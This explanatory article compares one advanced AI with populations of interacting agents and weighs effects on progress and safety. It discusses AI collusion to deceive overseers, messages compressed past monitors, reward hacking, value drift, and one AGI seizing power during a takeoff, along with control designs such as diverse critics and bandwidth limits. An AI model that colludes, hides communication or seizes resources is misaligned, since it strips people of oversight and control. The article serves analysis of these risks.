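# Many advanced AI systems or one: effects on the speed and safety of progress

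## What a population of AI systems is, and what it is compared with

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be one system far more capable than any other, or many systems that run at the same time, share information and learn from different tasks. People who write about AI disagree about whether many interacting systems would advance AI faster, or more evenly, than a single system. They also disagree about which would be safer. That is a separate question, because the faster route may also be the more dangerous one.

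The systems discussed here are mostly agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what they find. An agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Each agent runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers (the weights) set by training. A developer can load the same file onto thousands of machines, and each running copy, with its own context and memory, is called an instance. A population is a set of agents that are active at the same time and can affect one another, for example through shared messages, files or markets.

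### Number, variety and control

Much of the disagreement over "many AIs" comes from failing to distinguish how many agents there are, how much they differ and how control over them is divided. Control depends on who sets the agents' tasks, who can change the agents and who can switch them off.

AI systems in a population can differ in their models, experience and goals. Model diversity comes from separate training, with different weights, data and developers. Experience diversity comes from differences in agents' tasks, context, memory and learning since training. Agents have goal diversity when they are trying to achieve different things or serve different principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. For example, two copies of one model that negotiate for a buyer and a seller have goal diversity but no model diversity.

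| Case | Variety | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system alone | None | Undivided | A single self-improving machine |
| Many copies under one controller | Experience only, at least at first | Undivided | A laboratory running 10,000 copies of its own model |
| Many different systems under one controller | Model and experience | Undivided | A company that puts several developers' models on one project |
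| Many systems under different controllers | Any kind, and usually goals | Divided | The purchasing and sales agents of separate firms |

Many copies under one controller already exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents, all running on one internal model, that worked on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company chose the problem, moved agents onto it from other problems and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions fit, but one company controlled all the agents, so the run is poor evidence about what a society of independent AIs would do.

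Divided control does not guarantee variety among AI systems. Competing firms can rent the same model from one developer, in which case several controllers direct what is, in terms of its weights, a single system. The firms give the instructions, but the developer may still be able to alter the model or withdraw it from all of them at once.

The scale being considered also matters. OpenAI controlled its 10,000 agents but does not control rival laboratories. The term for control at the scale of the whole world is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.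 A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, much as a liberal democracy does. A world with billions of very different AI agents might therefore still be a singleton. It might even become one without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same basic values.

A world is unipolar if one actor holds the power and multipolar if several actors of comparable strength share it. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the words to ask whether one or several superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) will shape the future. Counting systems usually gives the same answer as counting powers, but it may not if ten thousand superintelligent copies all answer to one company. That world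 would look multipolar by the first count and unipolar by the second.

A thought experiment from the same paper illustrates why the difference matters. Suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single system dominates, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reason that in a large population, by the law of large numbers, about ten per cent of the systems will be aligned, so humanity will have advocates among them.

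But the law of large numbers applies only if the draws are close to independent. If each of *N* independent systems has a one in ten chance of being aligned, the aligned share has a standard deviation of 0.3/√*N*. For 10,000 systems that is 0.3 percentage points, so a share near ten per cent is almost certain. If the 10,000 are copies of one model, there has been only one draw. There is then a one in ten chance that nearly all of them are aligned, the same odds as for a single system, and otherwise nearly none are. The argument is therefore reassuring only if the systems differ from one another, however many there are. Agents that check one another's work face the same problem when their errors are correlated, meaning that different systems tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same way.

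### How copies come to differ, and how they interact

If copies start out identical, it is not obvious how a thousand of them could bring more to a problem than one. The answer lies mostly in context, the text and other data that an instance has in front of it at a given moment. A language model's output depends on its context as well as its weights, and usually on some random choice among likely next words. Two instances with different instructions diverge at the first step, and the gap tends to widen, because whatever an agent writes or finds goes into its context and shapes the next step. OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the fluid problem that called for a proof and gave other groups versions that called for a disproof. Groups that start like this soon hold different half-finished results, even while every agent runs on the same weights. (Their immediate aims differ as well,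 though they still serve one principal.)

Differences that come only from context are temporary. Differences last longer when an agent keeps a memory, such as notes that it saves and reads at the start of a later task, or when one group works from shared files that another group cannot open. Further training creates deeper differences because it changes the weights.

A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, ranks these differences by how closely related two systems are. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The closest pair is two bit-for-bit identical states of one system. Next come an earlier and a later state of the same agent, then copies that branched from a common memory, then copies with the same network but no shared memory. In more distant pairs, the networks themselves differ because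 further training has turned one into the other or produced both from a common ancestor. The most distant pairs began training from different random numbers, had different training altogether, or have different architectures. Experience diversity covers the closer pairs and model diversity the more distant ones. Further training doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is experience that changes the network's weights.

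People disagree about whether copies of a model could pool what they learn separately. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that systems derived from one model should collaborate better than humans do, because each can understand what another writes and any fine-tune (extra training for some purpose) can be shared with all of them. One reply is that sharing what each copy learns this way works only if fine-tunes can be combined, and they seem not to combine well. Training on one task slightly degrades performance on others, so a million separately trained copies probably could not be merged into one model of the same size that is good at all million tasks. If that is right, copies that keep learning on the job will become increasingly different in ways that are hard to reverse, and they will be able to share mainly what they can write down.

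Agents can share information in several ways. They can send each other messages. They can also read and write a common store, such as a code base or a folder of notes, and so influence agents they never message. In a market, prices carry information between agents even when their principals don't want to explain their decisions. Or a coordinating agent can assign tasks, collect the results and decide which agents receive them. The fluid-equation run combined two of these methods. Agents could message others in their own group, and OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to gather the most useful insights and pass them between groups as new prompts.

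The amount of information that AI systems can pass to each other may matter for oversight. Ngo hopes that members of a collective will be easier to interpret than the modules of a single AI, because they need some standardised language to pass information. He suggests that limiting how much they can pass could help. A commenter objects that a tight limit would push the members to compress their messages, and that well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

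None of this draws a sharp line between one system and many. Ngo distinguishes a collective from the modules of a single AI, which a developer trains together on one objective, and from a network of specialised services, each trained for its own task. Members of a collective are each generally intelligent, can swap roles, and may start out identical. A commenter proposes another test, which is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both sides keep pursuing something. The commenter doubts that the boundary is deep, and many arrangements fall in between.

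### What "faster", "balanced" and "safer" mean

Ngo compares a collective of AIs with a single AI that can do as much intellectual work as all the members combined. This is a sensible baseline for safety, since otherwise the larger side might look more dangerous merely because it is more capable. Because it assumes equal capability, it can't be used to compare speed, for which the natural baseline is equal resources, with the same computing power or money spent on one agent or on many. An experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds agents shows the effect of adding agents, but not whether one agent with the whole budget would have done as well.

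Speed means how fast AI capability rises in calendar time. This is a different thing from how quickly a group of agents solves a given problem, although the two connect if the agents' results go into building better AI. A takeoff is a period in which that loop takes hold, so that AI capability, or the number of agents, grows in a self-reinforcing way. (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the word more narrowly, for the stretch between an AI's coming into existence and its being at large and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.)

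A balanced trajectory can mean that different abilities grow together, so that judgement keeps up with coding skill, for example. It can also mean that no single project pulls far ahead of the rest. A large population of AI systems inside one laboratory could make the first kind of balance more likely and the second less likely.

Safety covers at least three dangers, and one can increase while another decreases. The first is misaligned action, which is conduct that an agent's principals do not want. It ranges from reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the task-setter did not intend) to an attempt to seize power. The second is conflict between systems, which can injure people even if every system faithfully serves somebody, just as war injures civilians. Collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that harms their principals or third parties, is grouped with conflict because both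 require at least two agents. The third is loss of human influence, the gradual or sudden end of people's say over what happens, which might come about without a fight and without any agent disobeying an instruction. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge that people are less likely to lose all influence in a multipolar world than in a unipolar one. They concede that a multipolar world brings a risk of persistent conflict that a unipolar one lacks, but they tentatively prefer it.

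Even with the dangers separated, "safer" can mean different things. When a reader asked what it meant in *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo answered that the main arguments for danger depend on properties such as agency, unbounded goals and lack of interpretability, so an AGI is safer if it has less of them. The reader disagreed, arguing that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe and that a design is safe only if it leads towards some outcome worth calling a success. A population of mild, easily stopped agents could therefore be safer in Ngo's sense without being safe in the reader's, if it didn't lead towards such an outcome.

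### Where the debate comes from

Early writers pictured a single mind. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a better successor, in an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, repeated Good's argument and expected the explosion between 2005 and 2030, though he also thought it could come about through large computer networks that "wake up". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in late 2008, and later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to Hanson, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless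 to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to many more readers. It treated the singleton and the multipolar world as separate cases, and also described a collective superintelligence made up of smaller intellects. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, such a system would be especially good at work that splits into parallel parts.

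There are four positions on whether many AI systems or one would make faster or safer progress. The first is that many interacting minds progress faster than a single mind, because they can search in more directions at once and build on what the others find. The second, which draws on Hanson's argument and a proposal by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, is that a community of differing minds develops more evenly and safely, because its members can check one another and none is likely to leap far ahead. The third, supported by Bostrom's case for a singleton, is that one well-controlled system is safer than many, because independent powers can fall into races and conflicts that none of them can end alone. The fourth is that there is less of a choice than there seems, because many interacting systems would come to act as one.

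## The view that many interacting minds progress faster

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a research group at Google, call the picture of a single ascending mind "almost certainly wrong". The intelligence explosion I. J. Good imagined fits that picture, since it needs only one machine at a time, each designing the next. They argue, mainly from history, that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group, while individual brains stayed much the same. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored know-how in institutions that outlived their members. The Sumerian accounting system was in that sense more intelligent than a scribe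 who kept its grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue the sequence. Agents can already split into copies, hand out subtasks and combine the results. A copy that meets a hard subproblem could then start a smaller group to work on it. Progress would come from richer societies of people and agents. "Institutional alignment", meaning roles and rules like those of courts and markets, would keep the agents in order.

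### How groups come to out-invent their members

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) proposes a mechanism for the historical argument. Muthukrishna and Henrich study cultural evolution, the way skills and beliefs change as people copy one another. They argue that most inventions come from lucky accidents, small improvements and, above all, the recombination of ideas that different people had held separately. For example, at least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Muthukrishna advises would-be innovators that "it's better to be social rather than smart" (*our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter*, LSE, 2016).

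A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how numbers alone can help. Each learner copies the most skilled person within reach. Most copies come out worse than the original, but a few come out better, and the next generation copies the best of those. Suppose that the typical copy falls short of the original by α and that β measures how widely the copies vary. With the bell-like curve that Henrich used (a Gumbel distribution), the best skill among *N* learners changes in each generation by about

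β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α.

If the gain is positive, skill accumulates, and if it is negative, the group slowly loses skill. The gain depends on group size only through its logarithm, so ten times as many learners add 2.3β whether the group started with ten members or ten thousand. Doubling the variation doubles the whole first term. More variation also means more bad copies, but these do no harm as long as learners can tell which copy is best. That is a large assumption for AI agents working on questions whose answers are hard to check.

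There is decent evidence that many interacting human minds progress faster. On the islands of Oceania, larger and better-connected populations had more tools and more complex ones. Larger cities produce more patents per person, though inventive people also move to cities, which would explain some of the difference. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In these, skill grew more over successive generations when participants could watch several predecessors, and they combined techniques from more than one of them. When Muthukrishna and colleagues began with experts and then cut the number of people each newcomer could learn from, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level.

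More contact does not always speed progress. When everyone can see everyone else's work, they tend to copy the same success, which reduces the variation that further progress depends on. Muthukrishna and Henrich think there is an optimal amount of connection and that real societies are still below it. AI agents that all read one shared folder could easily exceed that amount.

Applying any of this to AI raises a bigger difficulty. Humans had to become cleverer as groups because a human brain has a size limit, dies with its owner and passes on its contents slowly, mostly through speech. A developer can enlarge an AI system, copy it and keep everything it writes. One large system might therefore do internally what people have managed only in groups.

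### Learners that set one another problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that interaction would matter even to a mind without those limits, because a learner becomes only as clever as its surroundings require. They imagine a lone player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to enclose as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

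Researchers who train lone agents face the same limit, and to raise it they have to keep building new environments by hand. Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind call this the "problem problem". Interacting learners avoid this by becoming each other's environment. When one changes strategy, the other's best reply changes too, and once the second learns that reply, the first has a reason to change again. Neither has to set aside time for experiments, because doing whatever currently works best keeps leading them to new strategies. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

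The best examples come from self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and its surprising sacrifices in chess have influenced professional players. But AlphaZero is weak evidence that a population of different minds progresses faster, because it had one developer and one training process, and it trained against itself. It supports the value of interaction, which needs very little model diversity and does not require control to be divided.

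Autocurricula can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, each new strategy beats the last one until the first returns, and nobody improves. Learners that forget old strategies can do the same in richer games, so designers of self-play systems usually make the newest version play many varied earlier versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans, unlike other animals, escaped these cycles because of their exceptionally long cultural memory. They leave open whether interaction alone can generate enough variety. Research also lacks rules like Go's that settle who has won.

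### Voices inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also answer the idea of a self-sufficient mind by arguing that even a single mind contains a conversation. Their evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of them co-wrote. It examined reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues collected the chains that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas, and compared them with the output of ordinary models, including close relatives of the two.

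A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in the text: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely than its relative's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. Gemini also sorted each chain into distinct voices and rated their personalities. The reasoning models' voices differed more in agreeableness and neuroticism but less in conscientiousness. To test Gemini's judgments, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

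These counts can't show that the conversation helps, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that splits the model's internal activity into many separate features, picked one that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%. All four conversational behaviours increased along with accuracy, but so did how often the model checked its results and abandoned failed approaches.

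In one training experiment, researchers rewarded a small model only for correct puzzle answers in the right format. Over 250 steps its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning began to include self-questioning and comparisons of conflicting approaches, although neither was rewarded. The researchers also first trained some models on examples written as dialogues and others on monologues, with the same problems and correct answers in both. After 40 steps of the main training, accuracy was about 38% for the dialogue group and 28% for the monologue group. With a second base model, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. The dialogues may mostly have sped up learning, at least for the first base model, since a version without the preliminary training eventually caught up.

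It is unclear whether a "society" caused the improvement. Kim and colleagues count a phrase like "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, but a single careful person checking a sum says the same thing. The intervention shows that more of this style, or something that comes with it, makes a small model much better at one kind of puzzle. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

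Even if the society is real, it is not a reason to prefer a population of systems to a single one, because one model produced all of it. A developer who wanted the benefits of debate could train one model to debate with itself.

### The case for models that really differ

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that a model's internal critics share its gaps in knowledge. If the training data had nothing on some chemical interaction, a critic that runs on the same weights will generally miss it too. They say the same of "mixture of experts" models, whose internal components, called experts, learn together on one objective and so pick up the same blind spots.

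Proponents of this view expect three benefits from a group whose members really do reason differently. The group tries more hypotheses, and it keeps unpopular ones alive for longer, which mattered in the dispute over the cause of stomach ulcers. Early evidence favoured excess acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept investigating bacteria, and in the 1980s their line of work showed that bacteria were to blame. A group can also be careful and bold at the same time, which is hard for a single investigator, because some members can stay close to the evidence while others test unlikely ideas.

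Singer and Garzino Demo see some value in varying copies of one model through more random word choice and contrasting prompts, such as one for an economist and one for a political theorist. They expect more from using different models, whose errors they think are far less likely to coincide. Testing that expectation requires measuring how similar current models are.

They also claim that AI groups avoid most of the drawbacks of diversity in human groups, since differences in architecture cause no personal friction. This seems too quick. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem that doesn't depend on personality. In its model, each member of a group has a limited capacity *b* to spread over *M* fields of knowledge. Members who each study a different field reach skill *b* in it but share no common ground. If they all divide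 their capacity equally among the fields instead, they understand one another perfectly but reach only *b*/*M* in each. Larger groups can support more specialists, as New York can support doctors who treat one part of the kidney, but only if somebody covers the other parts and the specialists can find each other. AI agents with broad knowledge might soften this trade-off, but they would still have to make their work understandable to agents that hold different information.

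### What ten times as many agents would buy

Economists who study growth have a compact way to write down how much extra researchers help:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which new ones arrive, and *L* is the number of researchers, or in this case agents. The constant δ sets how productive research is when everything else is held fixed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the rate responds to more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast, and if it is 0, the extra researchers add nothing. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if old ideas mostly serve as tools for finding more, and negative if the easy ideas are found first and the remaining ones are harder to find.

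All else equal, ten times as many agents multiply the rate of progress by 10^λ, which is about 2.5 if λ = 0.4 and about 5 if λ = 0.7. A hundred times as many multiply it by about 6 and 25, respectively. These values of λ are illustrative, and only experiments with real teams of agents can show which is closer to the truth.

The main reason for λ to be below 1 is duplicated work. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading the same two authors and travelling among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite such cases to show that discoveries grow out of a shared pool of ideas. But when two people make the same discovery, progress is less than twice as fast as with one.

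Copies of one model should be especially prone to this. As a toy example, suppose a problem has ten possible approaches and each of ten agents picks one without consulting the others. If the agents have no shared preference, they will cover about 6.5 different approaches on average. If each has a 90% chance of picking the same favourite, they will cover about two. If speed were proportional to the number of approaches covered, going from one agent to ten would correspond to a λ of about 0.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Variety among agents could therefore raise λ without making any of them more capable, as could a coordinator that tells identical copies to try different things, which OpenAI used in its work on the fluid equations.

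The value of λ might even determine whether progress speeds itself up. If better AI makes agents cheaper, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*, the formula becomes d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(λ+φ). The percentage growth rate of *A* then rises over time if λ + φ is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. If φ is 0.5, for example, the growth rate falls when λ is 0.4 and rises when λ is 0.7.

The formula does treat agents as interchangeable, and it leaves out the equal-resources comparison with one agent that thinks for longer.

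### When differences cancel errors

For estimates, as opposed to searches, there is an exact statement of what variety is worth. Several agents guess a number, and the group's answer is the average of their guesses. The diversity prediction theorem says that

group error = average individual error − diversity.

Group error is the squared distance between the group's answer and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each guess and the truth, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each guess and the group's answer.

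If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 90, 105 and 120, the individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The mean guess is 105, and the guesses differ from it by 15, 0 and 15, so diversity is (225 + 0 + 225)/3 = 150. By the theorem, the group's squared error is 175 − 150 = 25, which matches the mean guess being off by 5.

This holds for any set of numbers, because deviations from an average always add up to zero, so it doesn't show that more diversity makes a group more accurate. If the last guess changes from 120 to 150, diversity rises from 150 to 650, but average individual error rises from 175 to 875, and the group's error rises from 25 to 225. More diversity helps only if average individual error rises by less than diversity does. A group benefits when its members' errors fall on both sides of the truth, which won't happen if the agents share the same bias.

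### The Hong–Page theorem and its critics

A stronger claim is that when groups search for a solution together, a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individual performers. Hong and Page (2004) reported this result in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on it, and others have cited it widely, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

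The theorem starts with a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one best. A problem solver is a fixed rule that takes a solution and returns one at least as good. Applying the rule a second time changes nothing, so a second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. There are three further assumptions:

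- Each solver, working alone, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can move away from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Solvers are drawn at random from the pool, which has unlimited copies of each. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers *N* and *N*₁ such that *N*₁ solvers drawn at random will outperform the best *N*₁ from a larger draw of *N*.

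In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson shows that the theorem as stated fails unless every solution has a different value. She thinks the corrected theorem is trivial. She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group of fifty, chosen by throwing the die fifty times, will almost certainly include all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that one solver, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random group therefore does better because it includes every solver. Page had recommended the theorem to employers choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants, but Thompson objects that it would apply only if the employers could clone the applicants.

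Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which does not depend on clones. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with slightly different settings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Solutions lie on a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. A solver is a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point is higher, and stops when none of the three leads higher. Over 1,000 random landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best individual solvers, and the random team did better 97.6% of the time. The best solvers do worse as a team because they are too alike. On one landscape, for example, all nine used steps of 4 and 12.

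Thompson reproduced the effect too, but she attributes it to randomness. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random team. Grim and colleagues reply that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. They also think the gap over tied values is easy to repair, as Page argued in 2015. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but he finds considerable value in her point about randomisation.

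Grim and colleagues themselves raise the more damaging criticism, which is that success in one place on a random landscape doesn't predict success elsewhere, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When they smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring points had similar heights, skill began to carry over from one problem to the next, and teams of experts typically beat diverse ones. Diverse teams regained the advantage in some other conditions, such as a larger pool of methods. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, go further and conclude that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity wins. Singer, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Garzino Demo (2026) claim a benefit from diversity only for problems that are difficult enough.

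The theorem compares a mixed group with copies of its best member, the feature Thompson found most absurd, but this comparison suits AI rather well. Nobody can hire fifty clones of the best applicant, but a laboratory can run fifty copies of its best model, although real copies diverge a little. Whether a mixture of models does better depends largely on the second assumption in the list, that wherever the group gets stuck, some member can move it on. If every available model learned from much the same data, there may be problems on which they all get stuck at the same place.

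## The view that a community of differing minds develops more evenly and more safely

Some people value a population of AI systems more for its steadiness than for its speed. Goertzel and Pitt made an early proposal of this kind in 2012, when they were working on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. They listed nine ways to make AGI more likely to be friendly to people. The seventh was to create a mutually supportive community of AGIs, an idea they credited to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. If the members are about equally powerful and have similar ethics, they will be in a position to correct any one of them that starts to go wrong.

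Goertzel and Pitt's argument is not really for variety, because they wanted AGIs that had similar ethics and could easily inspect and understand each other's minds. They therefore favoured designs that store much of their knowledge in explicit form. They treated differences in experience as an obstacle, because each copy of OpenCog would learn its own concepts, some with no neat equivalent in a shared language. They planned a translation mechanism, not yet built, to help the copies follow one another's thinking.

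They also did not claim that a community would prevent a sudden takeoff. They conceded that if one AGI's intelligence shot up while its ethics changed, the others would be powerless to stop it. They hoped that a single member of a mostly uniform community would find it hard to seize the resources that the others still held. They compared this to Bitcoin and file-sharing networks, which stay healthy as long as most participants follow the rules. But the other AGIs would need time to respond, so this protection depends on a slow takeoff and does little to bring one about.

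Another of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals was that an AGI should consult people and other AGIs while it modifies itself. They thought this might slow self-improvement and make it less likely to go badly wrong. It would work only if designers gave the AGI a strong motive to consult.

### Why one project might not leap ahead

Hanson gives a different reason to expect that no system will leap ahead. He thinks "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made tools, so there is no single thing to improve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he extends this even to insects, whose intelligence he thinks is largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. To overtake the world, a small project would have to improve thousands of tools faster than everyone else combined. Better software helps people write better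 software, but it helps the project's rivals too. If the project kept its discoveries secret, it would lose the income from selling them.

Hanson compares AI projects to firms. According to notes of a conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), he said Google's software advances gave it a big advantage in its industry but a small one relative to the world economy. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argues that a sudden local takeover needs a technology that arrives in one very large jump, improves abilities broadly and stays secret inside one project for a long time. He considers each of these rare, and all three together rarer still.

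Hanson's evidence is mostly historical. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large packages, and says research on innovation shows that most of the value comes from many small ones. He accepts that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans may be exceptions. Yudkowsky offered another in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that used none of what people had learned about Go and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed by size, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

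Hanson also proposed a test. If machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. He expected to find nothing special, because the spread of citations looks almost the same in most fields once each paper's count is taken as a multiple of its field's average. That regularity makes the test less convincing. Citations may simply follow a paper's rank within its field, and then the pattern would look the same however large the biggest advance was. (Hanson noticed this possibility but thought it unlikely.)

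A reader also objected that gradual progress on a system's parts can still produce a sudden change in what the whole system can do. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone produced an explosion, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

Hanson's argument, if correct, implies that progress would be evenly spread, but not that it would be slow. He expects rapid change across the world once AI can replace most human workers. He also thinks that having many systems would make it harder to keep AI values from drifting, which is a safety problem. The designers of one main system might be able to prevent drift, but with many systems of similar ability, preventing it would take strong global governance, which he calls "a tall order anytime soon".

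### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can get everything they want from superintelligence without building a single all-purpose agent. His alternative is Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Developing new services is one of these tasks, so AI could still speed up AI research. But no system would need to rewrite itself, because the system that builds a translator, for example, would be separate from the translator.

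Separating the components would let developers test each one on its own, limit the information it receives and keep using a version that has worked well. They could also ask several systems for competing proposals and have others criticise the proposals. Drexler considers diversity essential here, because systems that think alike can't provide independent checks.

Drexler argues that AI systems would find it harder to collude to deceive people if there were many of them with different histories and objectives, especially if any one of them could expose the plan. He says collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. He thinks good engineering would produce most of the obstacles to collusion anyway. For example, a critic that keeps no memory between problems can't build up a history of favours with the system it judges.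 He concludes that, in a suitable design, adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer. He reasons from design principles, without experiments.

Drexler doesn't claim that a world of AI services would be safe. People could use the services to do harm or to build dangerous agents, and linked services might behave like an agent that nobody designed. His checks also don't require divided control. One company could run every service, and the checks might catch a misaligned system without limiting the company.

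Hanson likes the general idea. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he describes it as related to his own argument, except that it concerns lumpy tasks rather than lumpy innovation. He also quotes several critics. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expects services to come first, but thinks a single agent would then outperform them at most tasks, because in deep learning, training one system to go straight from raw input to final result has usually beaten assembling separate parts. Another critic argues that individual services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

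Hanson answers with the economics of firms. Most scholars now think that unregulated firms would not become huge, although Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce giant monopolies. A firm does better to do a task itself if the task needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions or if a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. The analogy may not hold for AI. Large firms suffer because their staff misunderstand one another and have interests of their own, and copies of a single model might have less of both problems.

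Developments since 2019 have also made the services less separate than Drexler's report suggested. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had suggested that each task would get its own model, trained from scratch. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler restated his view with large language models in mind, and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But if a hundred services share a foundation model, they may also share its blind spots, which would make the services that critique proposals less independent of those that make them than his argument requires.

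### The dangers of concentrated power

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, is more worried about who controls AI. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, she lists the dangers of a world in which one organisation controls AGI:

- It could permanently fix values that much of the world rejects.
- It could stagnate, as large institutions often do when their mission gradually expands.
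- Competition for the top positions would favour ruthless people.
- One accident or successful attack could be catastrophic, and so much power in one place would attract attackers.
- It would probably spend less than a whole ecosystem would on looking for flaws in its AI, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily.
- Rivals who expected a takeover might strike first, perhaps with weapons that could destroy civilisation.

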